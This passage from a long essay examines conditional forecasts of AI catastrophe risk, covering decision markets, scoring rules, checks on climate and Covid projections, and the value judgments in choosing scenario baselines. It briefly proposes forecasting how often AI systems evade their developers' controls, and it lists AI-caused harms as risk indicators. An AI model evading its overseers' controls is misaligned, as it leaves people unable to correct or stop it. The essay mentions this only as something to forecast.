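Real forecasts raise the same difficulty. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* describes a 2022 market where traders put the chance of somebody using a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Traders may have expected NATO and Russian planes to clash. But a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and so more likely to do other dangerous things. The prices can't show how much of the gap came from the risk of a clash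 and how much from what the declaration would have revealed.

### Markets that advise decisions

This matters most to people who want to use such prices to make policy. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *My Best Idea* (2026), on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he first proposed "decision markets" in April 1996. In one market, traders bet on what an outcome will be if a decision goes one way, and in another they bet on the same outcome if it goes the other way. After the decision, the organisers cancel and refund the bets in the market whose condition was not met. Hanson's *Futarchy* extends this to a system of government. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure.

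Speculative markets are appealing because they are good at pooling what many people know. Hanson points out that they have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and Hewlett Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts.

The selection objection is that these prices are conditional on observing the decision. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised it in 2015 with an example of a society that chooses wrongly by following such markets. Dynomight's version uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The coin with the higher price when the market closes is flipped. Its contracts pay $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails,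 its price will fall and the trader will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the trader will win.

Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, in which everyone learned the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Traders did bid B far above A at first, but the final prices were right.

Even a market with no formal conditions can mislead in this way. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (July 2026) used price movements to estimate that Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate for the United States Senate, was lowering his party's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the news behind those movements changed only his chance of dropping out. If the same news also hurt the party's prospects with any other candidate, the estimate would be wrong.

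### Why honest forecasts need some randomness

Decision markets have another problem, even if nobody has hidden information. A market can only score forecasts for the option the decision-maker takes, so traders gain by steering the decision towards the option on which they can earn the most.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes how an expert could profit by misleading a manager who is choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. The expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, nobody tests the forecast for A, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert instead corrects A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert expects to profit from the correction.

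Othman and Sandholm formalised the problem in 2010. They showed that a decision-maker who always chooses the option that looks best can get a single expert to identify that option honestly. But in a market where several experts report in turn, no scoring rule gives every one of them an incentive to report honestly.

Chen and colleagues extended this result. They proved that payments can make honest forecasts strictly best if and only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option must expect the same payment for the same report, so nothing rewards the one who is right. If option *a* has probability *d* of being chosen, the remedy is to divide the usual score *s* by *d*:

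$$d \times \frac{s}{d} = s$$

The expected payment for each forecast then no longer depends on how likely the option is to be chosen, so experts gain nothing by influencing the choice.

But this is expensive, because an option with a 1% chance of being chosen needs payments a hundred times the usual size, and the possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The decision-maker must also sometimes take an option that the forecasts rate as worse. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would credibly promise to do this. Governments seem even less likely to promise to choose at random whether to sign a treaty on AI.

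*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows an exception that could help expert panels. Under certain technical conditions, the decision-maker needn't randomise if experts report at the same time without seeing one another's answers. Each expert is then unsure which option the combined reports will favour, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as randomising.

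### Hanson's replies

Hanson listed the selection problem in the slides for *Conditional Markets*, a 2002 talk. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, he accepts that the coin prices are biased, but attributes the bias to new information appearing after traders set a price and before somebody decides. He advises organisers to announce exactly when the decision will come and to let people with inside information trade beforehand, so that the prices already reflect everything the decision will be based on.

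The treaty example shows why this can work. Its misleading figures come from forecasts made before anyone knows whether the danger will be visible. A market held afterwards would put the risk at 30% with the treaty and 60% without it, or at 2% and 5%, and so favour the treaty either way. Hanson also suggests adding "wait" as an option when the time of the decision is uncertain. In the example, the risk is 10.4% if the treaty is signed now. Waiting and leaving the decision to later politics gives the overall risk of 14.1%, so the market would correctly favour signing now.

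*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision itself. Suppose traders each know a little about whether an economic crisis is coming, and the market is deciding on a rescue package. If people believe that the market approves rescues only when a crisis is near, they will take approval as a sign of a crisis, and the market may reject a package that would have helped. This seems right in principle, but the size of the effect is unclear. There is little evidence from practice. Ford's internal markets were too optimistic about car features with low prices, possibly because traders assumed that any feature the company bothered to test must have some merit.

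Hanson's other remedy is to leave some decisions to chance, but whether it works depends on which bets count. If a coin toss settled 5% of the treaty decisions and all the bets still counted, the forecasts would be 22.6% with a treaty and 10.2% without, barely better than with no coin toss. If bets counted only when the coin had decided, the forecasts would be the correct 10.4% and 21.5%.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a milder version that randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go through. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and in the treaty example they would. Without that condition, the forecast for "no treaty" rises only from 9.8% to 10.6%. With it, the "no treaty" forecast is 48%, compared with 24% for "treaty". These figures correctly show that the treaty halves the risk,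 though only in worlds where governments were going to sign.

Voiding most bets also makes prices cheap to manipulate. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that if bets count 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time, a company could bet about 160 times the value of a government contract to distort prices and still expect to profit. An AI company with a lot to lose from a treaty would have a similar incentive.

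AI treaties fit Hanson's conditions badly. Negotiations last for years, governments hold secret intelligence, and companies know things about unreleased models that they would not reveal by trading. No one could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, either. Decision markets might still be useful for narrower questions, such as whether a testing law reduces the number of serious incidents.

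### Asking forecasters a better question

Researchers who survey experts can try to get the figure with "do" in it by stating in the question who imposes the policy, when and why. An expert who is told "Suppose the main AI powers sign this treaty in March 2028 as part of a trade deal they had already planned" has no reason to infer that AI has become frightening. But the reason for a treaty may affect how well it works, because governments that sign out of fear will probably enforce it more seriously than governments that sign to close a trade deal. The stated reason should therefore be one that could plausibly produce the treaty under consideration.

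Fixing the background facts is more reliable when researchers know which facts matter. In the example, they would ask for the risk with and without a treaty, once assuming visible danger and once assuming none. They would then average the answers using the same 30% chance of visible danger for both policies. But the number of questions grows quickly, so three yes-or-no facts and two policies require sixteen estimates. The facts must also be ones the treaty can't change. For example, holding the speed of AI progress fixed would hide any benefit a treaty has from slowing that progress.

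Asking for the mechanism is a good way to check an answer, though it doesn't work well for producing one. An expert who gives a risk of 24% with a treaty and 10% without might realise, when asked how the treaty raises the risk, that it doesn't. But a clever expert could also invent a story, such as treaties driving research into secret laboratories. A believable mechanism can also exist alongside a misleading correlation, as the no-fly zone example shows.

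Researchers could also ask an expert about two worlds that are identical until the day of the decision. These are easier to picture if the vote is close. In one world, the United States Senate ratifies the treaty with exactly the 67 votes it needs, and in the other, the treaty falls one vote short. For the same reason, Hanson has suggested election markets that count only when the result is nearly tied. Dynomight objects that a close result can have effects of its own, and a treaty that barely passes may not last long. The expert's answer also applies only to the kind of world they have in mind, so this question works best after the researchers have fixed the main background facts.

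For AI policy, the most practical approach is probably to name a policy, give its date and the reason for it, and make separate estimates depending on one or two background facts, such as whether a serious accident has already happened. The Delphi study did none of this, so some of its experts may have assumed that a world trying to reduce the risks was also more competent in other ways.

Randomisation remains possible for smaller measures. Dynomight proposes collecting plans for a hundred expensive trials, having people bet on the results, running a random 5% of the trials, and using the forecasts to choose which others to fund. A regulator could similarly ask forecasters how many additional dangerous flaws a stricter audit of AI models would find, then assign some models to that audit at random.

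## Can a likelihood for a path not taken be checked?

If a regulator randomly assigns some AI models to a stricter audit, forecasters can later check their estimates for models with and without it against what happened. Most scenario-conditional likelihoods never get such a test, because the world follows only one path. It can match at most one of the five scenarios in the IPCC's 2021 assessment, and will probably match none of them exactly. A forecaster whose estimate looks wrong can also reply that the scenario didn't happen. That was a fair defence of Imperial College's figure of 510,000 deaths, but someone with a bad model could use it too.

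*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right for the conditions that could still occur once people have seen it, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the conditions that could not. Suppose two experts both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 8.6% under guarded development, but one puts it at 23% under fast development and the other at 60%. If development is guarded, both experts get the same score, as do traders in a decision market who disagree only about the rejected option.

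Nobody can directly check a likelihood for a path not taken, but researchers can check the method that produced it, as they have for climate projections and for Covid-19.

### Correcting old climate projections

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues tested 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001. They included only publications that gave future carbon dioxide concentrations as well as temperatures, so the test used conditions the original modellers had written down.

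The first test compared projected with observed warming from publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. A projection passed if the 95% interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed. Of the other seven, four showed too much warming and three showed too little.

But a model with perfect physics would fail this test if its users had guessed emissions badly. The second test therefore measured how much warming each projection showed for a given increase in forcing, the push on the planet's energy balance from human activity:

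$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\text{warming}}{\text{increase in forcing}}$$

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming a doubling would bring at the same rate of warming per unit of forcing. Hausfather and colleagues compared this with the same quantity calculated from observations, and 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with it.

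The best-known case is a 1988 study by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. They ran one model under three scenarios. Scenario A had very high emissions, C had drastic cuts, and B, which they described as "perhaps the most plausible", was in between.

| Scenario | Forcing compared with reality | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
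|---|---|---|---|
| A | rose 97% faster | too high | consistent |
| B | rose 27% faster | too high, by about 54% | consistent |
| C | roughly constant after 2000 | too low | too high |

The forcing in Scenario B was too high, mainly because Hansen's team overestimated methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing the warming ratio of 1.54 by the forcing ratio of 1.27 corrects for this and leaves the model's response only about 21% too strong, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Without the correction, Scenario B looks like a clear failure. The corrected result also gives some reason to trust the model's projection for Scenario A, a path the world clearly did not take.

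The correction fails in Scenario C because it assumes that warming is proportional to forcing. The oceans take decades to respond fully, so temperatures keep rising after forcing levels off, and the ratio makes the response look too strong. The same model passes on two paths and fails on the third, probably more because of a limit of the method than a fault in the physics. Unfortunately, policymakers often most want to know about sharp departures from the current course.

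The correction can also show that a projection was right by luck. A 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell passed the first test but failed the second, because it left out every influence except carbon dioxide and offset the missing forcing with too strong a climate response. However, uncertainty about past forcing makes the second test easier to pass. The average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. The correction therefore did not make the projections look more accurate on average, but it is useful because it separates errors in predicting what people would do from errors in modeling the climate.

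### The Covid-19 scenario hub

Epidemics are a harder test because their drivers change within weeks. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths over 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. In most rounds, the scenarios combined two levels of each of two assumptions, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. The hub merged the teams' results into one projection.

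Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, compared these projections with what happened. No scenario matched reality exactly, so they looked for the weeks in which one came close. They first dropped 79 of 400 weeks because a variant not anticipated in the scenarios had reached half of American infections by then. For the rest, they chose the scenario whose assumptions about vaccination and variants were nearest to later data, keeping two when they couldn't tell from the data which was nearer. That left 292 weeks.

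In those weeks, the hub's 95% intervals contained the actual figure about 79% of the time. The intervals were too narrow, though much better than those of the typical individual model, which managed only about 40%. Howerton and colleagues also compared the hub with two simple alternatives, using a score that penalises wide intervals as well as misses:

- Against a model that assumed current levels would continue, the hub's error was 39–58% lower, depending on the outcome.
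- Against forecasts made only four weeks ahead, its error was 41–104% higher.

The four-week forecasts usually had much more recent data, which helps explain why they outperformed the hub. But the hub also had an advantage, because the evaluators picked its best-fitting scenarios afterwards, while the forecasters had only one attempt.

This approach makes it harder to blame every failure on the scenario. Two rounds in 2021 used a range of transmissibility for the Delta variant that included most later estimates, but the projections still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Protection from vaccines faded faster than the modellers expected, and people changed their behaviour. The weeks and scenarios closest to reality gave the best results in only 24 of 42 comparisons, so some of the other projections were accurate despite less realistic assumptions.

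Two gaps in the evaluation matter for policy. Howerton and colleagues found no good data on how well people complied with measures such as distancing, so they had to treat all the scenarios about those measures as equally realistic. They also did not test whether the hub correctly projected the difference a measure would make, which a government needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it. They suggest rerunning the models under the conditions that occurred, which would at least give a cleaner test of the models themselves.

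### What is missing for AI

These checks relied on a measured driver, an outcome that occurred many times, and a model explicit enough for researchers to rescale or rerun it.

| | Global temperature | Covid-19 | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured driver | forcing | vaccination and variants, but not compliance | computing and laws, but not the quality of safety work |
| Repeated outcomes | every year | every week, in every state | none |
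| Model that can be rerun | yes | yes | rarely, since most estimates are expert judgments |

Researchers can count advanced chips and read laws, but checking how carefully developers test their systems is more like checking compliance with social distancing, which nobody could do. Estimates are also difficult to rerun, because an expert who gave a figure in 2022 can't go back to knowing only what they knew then. A chain of explicit steps such as Carlsmith's is easier to update, because an analyst can replace one assumption with what happened and multiply the probabilities again, although the remaining steps are still judgments.

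One way to get round the problem of having a single history is to use an artificial world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests language models on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts what will happen later. The researchers can copy the saved game, make one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 extra gold, and play both versions to the end. They then have a true answer for each branch and can compare the two to find the effect of the change.

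Testing forecasters on the game Freeciv could show whether they are good at predicting the effects of interventions in general. Across 30 models, accuracy in the game had an encouraging but modest correlation of 0.43 with accuracy on real-world questions. But the game's players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not transfer to adaptive, human-like opponents. A good score in Freeciv would be very weak evidence that the risk from fast AI development is 23% and not 60%.

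### Why safe years say little about a 5% estimate

The missing outcomes would be a problem even if everyone agreed which pathway the world had taken. Suppose one expert puts the risk of catastrophe over some period at 5% and another puts it at 0.1%, and we begin by thinking them equally likely to be right. If the period passes safely, the probability that the first expert is right becomes

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.999} \approx 49\%$$

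We learn almost nothing from one period without a catastrophe, because both experts expected to survive it. If the true risk were 5% per period, it would take 59 independent periods for the chance of seeing no catastrophe to fall below 5%. A single year is even weaker evidence if the 5% covers the rest of the century, particularly if most of the danger comes after AI reaches a level it has not yet reached. A period may also be safe because people heeded a warning.

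High estimates are much easier to refute. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about superintelligence is put at 99%, a rival estimate is 5%, and we again start with even odds. If somebody built superintelligence with something like current techniques and people were still alive long afterwards, the probability that the 99% estimate was right would fall to about 1%. Their claim could therefore be refuted, but only if somebody builds superintelligence this way, and if the claim is right, nobody will be left to confirm it.

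Lower thresholds for catastrophe also make likelihoods easier to check. The Delphi panel's definition included losses above $100 billion by 2030, so people will know fairly soon whether such events happened. But they may still disagree about which of the study's two loosely described scenarios governments followed.

### Scoring smaller and earlier events

Forecasters can test themselves on events that come sooner, such as AI incidents, new capabilities and the adoption of policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. On four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI achieved, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad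 by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a later survey in which the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched that score soon after the survey closed.

The superforecasters also gave much lower estimates of extinction from AI. Those estimates may have been too low as well, but the tournament gives little support for that conclusion. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. People's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

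Capability forecasts may also test the less important part of the disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked for forecasts of the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. If the same is true of catastrophe, it is better to score forecasts of incidents than forecasts of test results. Forecasters could predict, for example, how often AI systems will evade their developers' controls under a given set of safety rules.

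Forecasters can also commit in advance to what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to produce 75 questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. One question is whether AI systems will, by 2030, cause one of several specified harms, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. A panel of eight superforecasters then estimated how likely these events were and how much each would change their view of the risk.

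Suppose a forecaster puts the extinction risk at 4%, gives an indicator a 10% chance of occurring, and would revise that risk to 13% if the indicator occurred and 3% if it didn't. These figures are consistent, since 0.1 × 13% + 0.9 × 3% = 4%. If the indicator occurs and the forecaster stays at 4% but has no other new information, we can fairly ask why. But the indicator's occurrence can't show that 13% was the right estimate. Even the most informative question scored only about 6% of the maximum possible value of information, so good indicators would still leave most of the uncertainty.

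### Recording what counts as each pathway

Checking works better if forecasters write down beforehand how to tell which pathway the world has taken. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the British Government Office for Science describes five futures that are "not mutually exclusive" and expects the real one to include elements of each. That suits their purpose, which is to test policies against a range of conditions, and the office gives no likelihoods. But if someone attached a risk estimate to one of these futures, nobody could tell later whether that future had occurred and the estimate could be checked.

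A vote is one way to settle which scenario occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute asks members of its expert panel, LEAP, to predict what share of the panel will choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The vote will produce a definite result, but a predicted share is not a probability. An expert who answers 23% for rapid progress might be certain that 23% of the panel will vote for it. The institute at first reported such answers as probabilities, then corrected the wording after criticism in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

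For policy pathways, public facts would be better than votes. A forecaster could specify which law must be in force by what date, and who will judge whether companies comply with it. The forecaster should also state in advance what would end the comparison. The Covid-19 evaluators had to decide afterwards that an unexpected variant invalidated a scenario, and a forecaster with a reputation to protect might find such a reason whenever a forecast went badly.

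With pathways defined in this way, researchers could ask for many short-range conditional forecasts and score those whose conditions occur. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was a tournament in which people estimated the chance of one event given the outcome of another. An AI version might ask for the chance of a serious incident within a year if a legislature passes an audit law, and if it doesn't. One forecast in each pair could then be scored. If forecasters gave a 5% chance to each of 100 incidents whose conditions occurred, about five should happen if the forecasts were accurate. Fifteen would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low, provided the incidents were mostly independent. A single 5% estimate of catastrophe can't be tested this way. The scores would show whether forecasters can predict incidents in places that adopt a law, but not whether they know what the law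 does, since legislatures don't adopt laws at random. People who predict ordinary incidents well also may not be good at predicting catastrophes.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) discusses reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting the answers of another skilled panel. This method can score any question, including one that never resolves because the path was not taken, and it gives forecasters a reason to think hard about it. But it measures agreement instead of accuracy, so two panels with the same blind spot would both score well.

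## What value judgments go into choosing and designing the scenarios?

Before forecasters can record which pathway the world has taken, somebody has to decide which pathways to describe. Evidence alone can't settle that decision, because it also depends on values, meaning views about what is good, fair or worth worrying about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives the following risks of AI catastrophe:

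| Pathway | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No safety effort at all | 50% |
| A race in which governments repeal today's rules | 30% |
| Today's rules, unchanged | 20% |
| Stricter testing rules | 12% |
| A halt that holds for 50 years | 3% |

People can draw very different messages from these same five figures, depending on which pathway they treat as the baseline, which pathways they leave out, what they call them and what else they count.

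### The baseline

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published three scenarios in its 2024 outlook, and oil demand peaked before 2030 in all of them. A year later it revived its Current Policies Scenario, last used in 2019, which assumes that governments add nothing to their existing policies. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that oil demand in this scenario rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 113 million in 2050. The IEA also kept its Stated Policies Scenario, which, as Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* explains, adds policies that governments say they intend to introduce and that the agency thinks they probably will. Both headlines are accurate, but they describe different scenarios in the same outlook.

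Commentators disagreed about which scenario deserved to be the default. NCEA's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* (2026) welcomed the IEA's revived Current Policies Scenario as a "more realistic baseline", arguing that the agency's recent scenarios had relied on aspirations and promises. The Star's *IEA's bullish oil outlook is a nod to Trump* (2025), a Reuters column, linked the revived scenario to pressure from the American government, whose energy secretary had called a peak in oil demand "nonsensical". S&P Global (2025) called it the "base scenario". Kate Dourian, writing for the Arab Gulf States Institute, observed that it drew more comment than the other scenarios. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* presented current and stated policies as two views based on different assumptions. The IEA kept the revived scenario in the next edition, under the title *The Current Policies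 Scenario* (2026).

Both baselines involve a value judgment. Leaving out announced policies treats governments' promises as worthless, while including them requires the IEA to judge which governments are sincere. The name "current policies" is also incomplete, because the two scenarios differ in how fast new technologies spread as well as in policy.

For AI, the baseline could be a race, today's rules or no safety effort (though Christiano doubted that "no effort" was a coherent idea). In the example, stricter testing rules lower the risk by 38 percentage points compared with no effort, by 18 compared with a race and by 8 compared with today's rules. A campaigner for the rules would naturally quote the 38, and an opponent would quote the 8. If governments had already promised the stricter rules, somebody could treat those as the baseline, so that adopting them would count as no reduction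 in risk and keeping today's rules would count as adding 8 points.

The baseline also affects who gets credit and blame. If the baseline is a race, a government that keeps its existing rules can claim to have cut the risk from 30% to 20%. If the baseline is today's rules, that government gets no credit, and one that repeals them is blamed for adding 10 points. Today's rules are probably the most useful baseline for a legislature considering a new law. A "no effort" baseline is better for estimating the combined effect of all safety work, but that effect can't be credited to any single law.

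### The range, and when to drop a scenario

Designers have to decide what kind of world their highest scenario describes. Van Vuuren and colleagues found that a rich world running on fossil fuels and a poor, divided one could produce similarly high emissions. They based their High scenario on the poor world, partly because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more interesting to researchers who study damage. The probability of passing 3°C would be about the same in the rich world, but more people could afford sea walls and air conditioning. The designers of an AI race scenario would similarly have to decide whether the racing countries grow rich together or drift towards war.

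Scenario designers also have to decide when a future is too unlikely to include. In the High scenario, people burn considerably more fossil fuel than the world's reserves, which are the known deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. But they burn less than the world's total resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those that are currently too expensive to extract. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged this plausible, but a stricter team could have disagreed based on the same geology.

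The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that decisions like this always involve values. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

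In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument to decisions that scientists make earlier in their work. In one of her examples, experts looked at the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Classifying borderline slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while classifying them as healthy could leave people exposed.

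The same reasoning gives a rule for including a scenario. Let *p* be its probability, *w* the cost of preparing for it if it never happens, and *d* the damage from being unprepared if it does. Including it is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{w}{w + d}$$

If needless preparation costs $2 million and being unprepared costs $100 million, the threshold for including a scenario is a probability of about 2%. If needless preparation costs $50 million instead, the threshold is 33%. Two teams could therefore agree that a scenario has a 10% chance and still reasonably disagree about whether to include it.

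Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave other people to weigh the consequences. A scientist who tests a vaccine may not know whether doctors will give it to children or vets will give it to animals, so the scientist can't set one standard of evidence that suits both. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. Gregor Betz responded to this problem in 2013 by proposing that scientists hedge their statements until nobody could reasonably doubt them. A team that is unsure about the 10% can report a range of 1–30%, or say only that it can't rule out the outcome.

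Jeffrey's and Betz's replies work fairly well for the likelihood of an outcome under a given scenario, which the IPCC reports as a range. They work less well for the choice of scenarios, because each scenario must be either included or left out. If designers followed Jeffrey, they would publish a probability for every candidate scenario and let readers apply their own thresholds. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to give probabilities, so they have to apply one threshold for all readers. Declining to judge the likelihood of human choices therefore makes this value judgment harder to avoid. Van Vuuren and colleagues hedge as Betz recommends, by acknowledging that the future might fall outside their range, but a city planner who has climate data only for the seven scenarios can't do much with that warning.

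An AI panel would face the same problem with the race in the example. If its members thought governments were very unlikely to repeal today's rules, they might leave the race out. Readers would then not learn that repeal would add 10 points to the risk, which a government considering repeal might need to know.

### The options left out

The IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming have relied heavily on growing crops, burning them for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, a technology that hardly existed. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, examined 76 scenarios with a likely chance of staying below 2°C. In these, the world could emit another 600–1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before temperatures peaked, about 15–30 years' worth at the current rate. In many of them, people also removed a comparable amount from the air, mainly by this method.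 The crops typically covered one to two times the area of India, at a time when the world had one large demonstration plant for this method. *The ethics of negative emissions* reports that about 87% of the IPCC's 2°C scenarios, and all of its 1.5°C scenarios, include carbon removal.

One reason is that the models often look for the cheapest way to meet a temperature target and give less weight to costs that come later. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50 and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $200. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the later cost counts as

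$$\frac{200}{1.05^{50}} \approx \$17$$

so the cheapest plan is to emit now and remove later. With a rate of 1%, the later cost counts as $122, and the cheapest plan is to cut emissions today. The discount rate depends partly on how fast people expect the economy to grow, but also on how much they think the interests of later generations should count.

Anderson and Peters call relying on carbon removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble", because poor communities with low emissions would suffer most if it failed. They support research into it but think governments should plan as if it won't work at scale. A letter in *Science*, reproduced in Geoengineering Monitor's *The promise of negative emissions*, objected that their description would sideline options the world might need. Anderson and Peters replied that relying on removal is like letting someone jump into a raging torrent because we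 might later invent a way to save them.

Leaving removal out would also have changed the message a lot. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson says that without removal, holding warming to 1.5°C would require the whole world economy to stop emitting carbon dioxide within a decade. A set with both kinds of scenario would have let governments see how much they were relying on removal, but very few studies had explored how to stay below 2°C without it. The low likelihoods of passing 2°C were therefore conditional on removal technology working, which no government could simply choose. The 2026 set makes this dependence easier to see by giving large removals their own scenario, Low-to-Negative, although Low may use some removal too.

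Other options are missing almost entirely. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, notes that the models hardly cover futures without economic growth. In *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues set an upper limit on meat consumption slightly above the World Health Organization's recommendations. None of the 305 scenarios that report meat consumption met it. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) to a separate project.

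For AI, the most important omission would probably be a permanent or very long halt. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues covered only existing practice and "pragmatic" efforts. Dangerous capabilities still had an estimated 12% chance of causing a catastrophe after those efforts, which readers could easily mistake for the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. In the invented example, a panel that leaves out the halt would report that the risk is at least 12% whatever governments do, while a panel that includes it would report that governments could reduce the risk to 3%.

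But including a halt can mislead too. The 3% assumes that the halt holds for 50 years, although governments might not yet be able to enforce one. A halt scenario could therefore depend on untested inspection methods, much as the 2°C scenarios depended on carbon removal. The panel should state that condition next to the number.

### Scenarios that steer policy

Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study the relationship between science and politics, argued in 2018 that the IPCC's scenarios influence which futures people consider possible. Once most routes to 2°C included carbon removal, politicians and researchers could treat it as a normal part of climate policy, while options that nobody had modelled got less attention. *Scenarios* likewise describes how removal came to seem inescapable, at the expense of perhaps more realistic alternatives that modellers explored less often.

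This influence is difficult to measure. Negotiators favoured RCP2.6, the lowest of the pathways published around 2011, because it was compatible with the 2°C target. But Anderson and Peters complained in 2016 that carbon removal was almost absent from policy discussions, and that many policymakers didn't realise how much of it the models assumed. This suggests that the scenarios may have mattered more by making 2°C look achievable with gradual cuts than by promoting removal. Without them, governments might have cut emissions faster or abandoned the target.

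An assessment of AI could make a race seem inevitable in a similar way. If companies build ever more powerful systems in every published pathway, officials have little reason to ask how they would verify a halt. Nobody then pays for research on verification, and a halt remains impractical. Participants at the IPCC's 2023 workshop in Bangkok noticed this problem with climate policy. They pointed out that something infeasible today may become feasible later, and asked how much the IPCC itself influences that change.

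### Numbers and names

The number of scenarios affects which one people regard as normal. For its 2000 scenarios, the IPCC's writing team chose an even number of storylines partly so that none would look like the central case. The 2026 set has seven scenarios, including one called Medium, which is easy to mistake for the most likely one, though its designers don't consider it so. Users also tend to favour particular scenarios. *Scenarios* recounts that researchers often used IS92a, one of six scenarios from 1992, as their baseline despite explicit advice to use the full range. Researchers later used RCP8.5 in a similar way.

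In the AI example, today's rules are in the middle of the five pathways, and stricter testing looks ambitious. If a panel leaves out the race and the world with no safety effort, only today's rules, stricter testing and a halt remain. Stricter testing then looks like the moderate compromise, although its risk is 12% in both lists.

Participants at the IPCC workshop wanted clearer scenario names, and some suggested putting the climate information first. The 2026 set's emissions-based names, such as "High", partly do this. Policies are harder to name neutrally. For example, "Pragmatic mitigations" suggests that refusing them would be unreasonable and that anything stronger is impractical.

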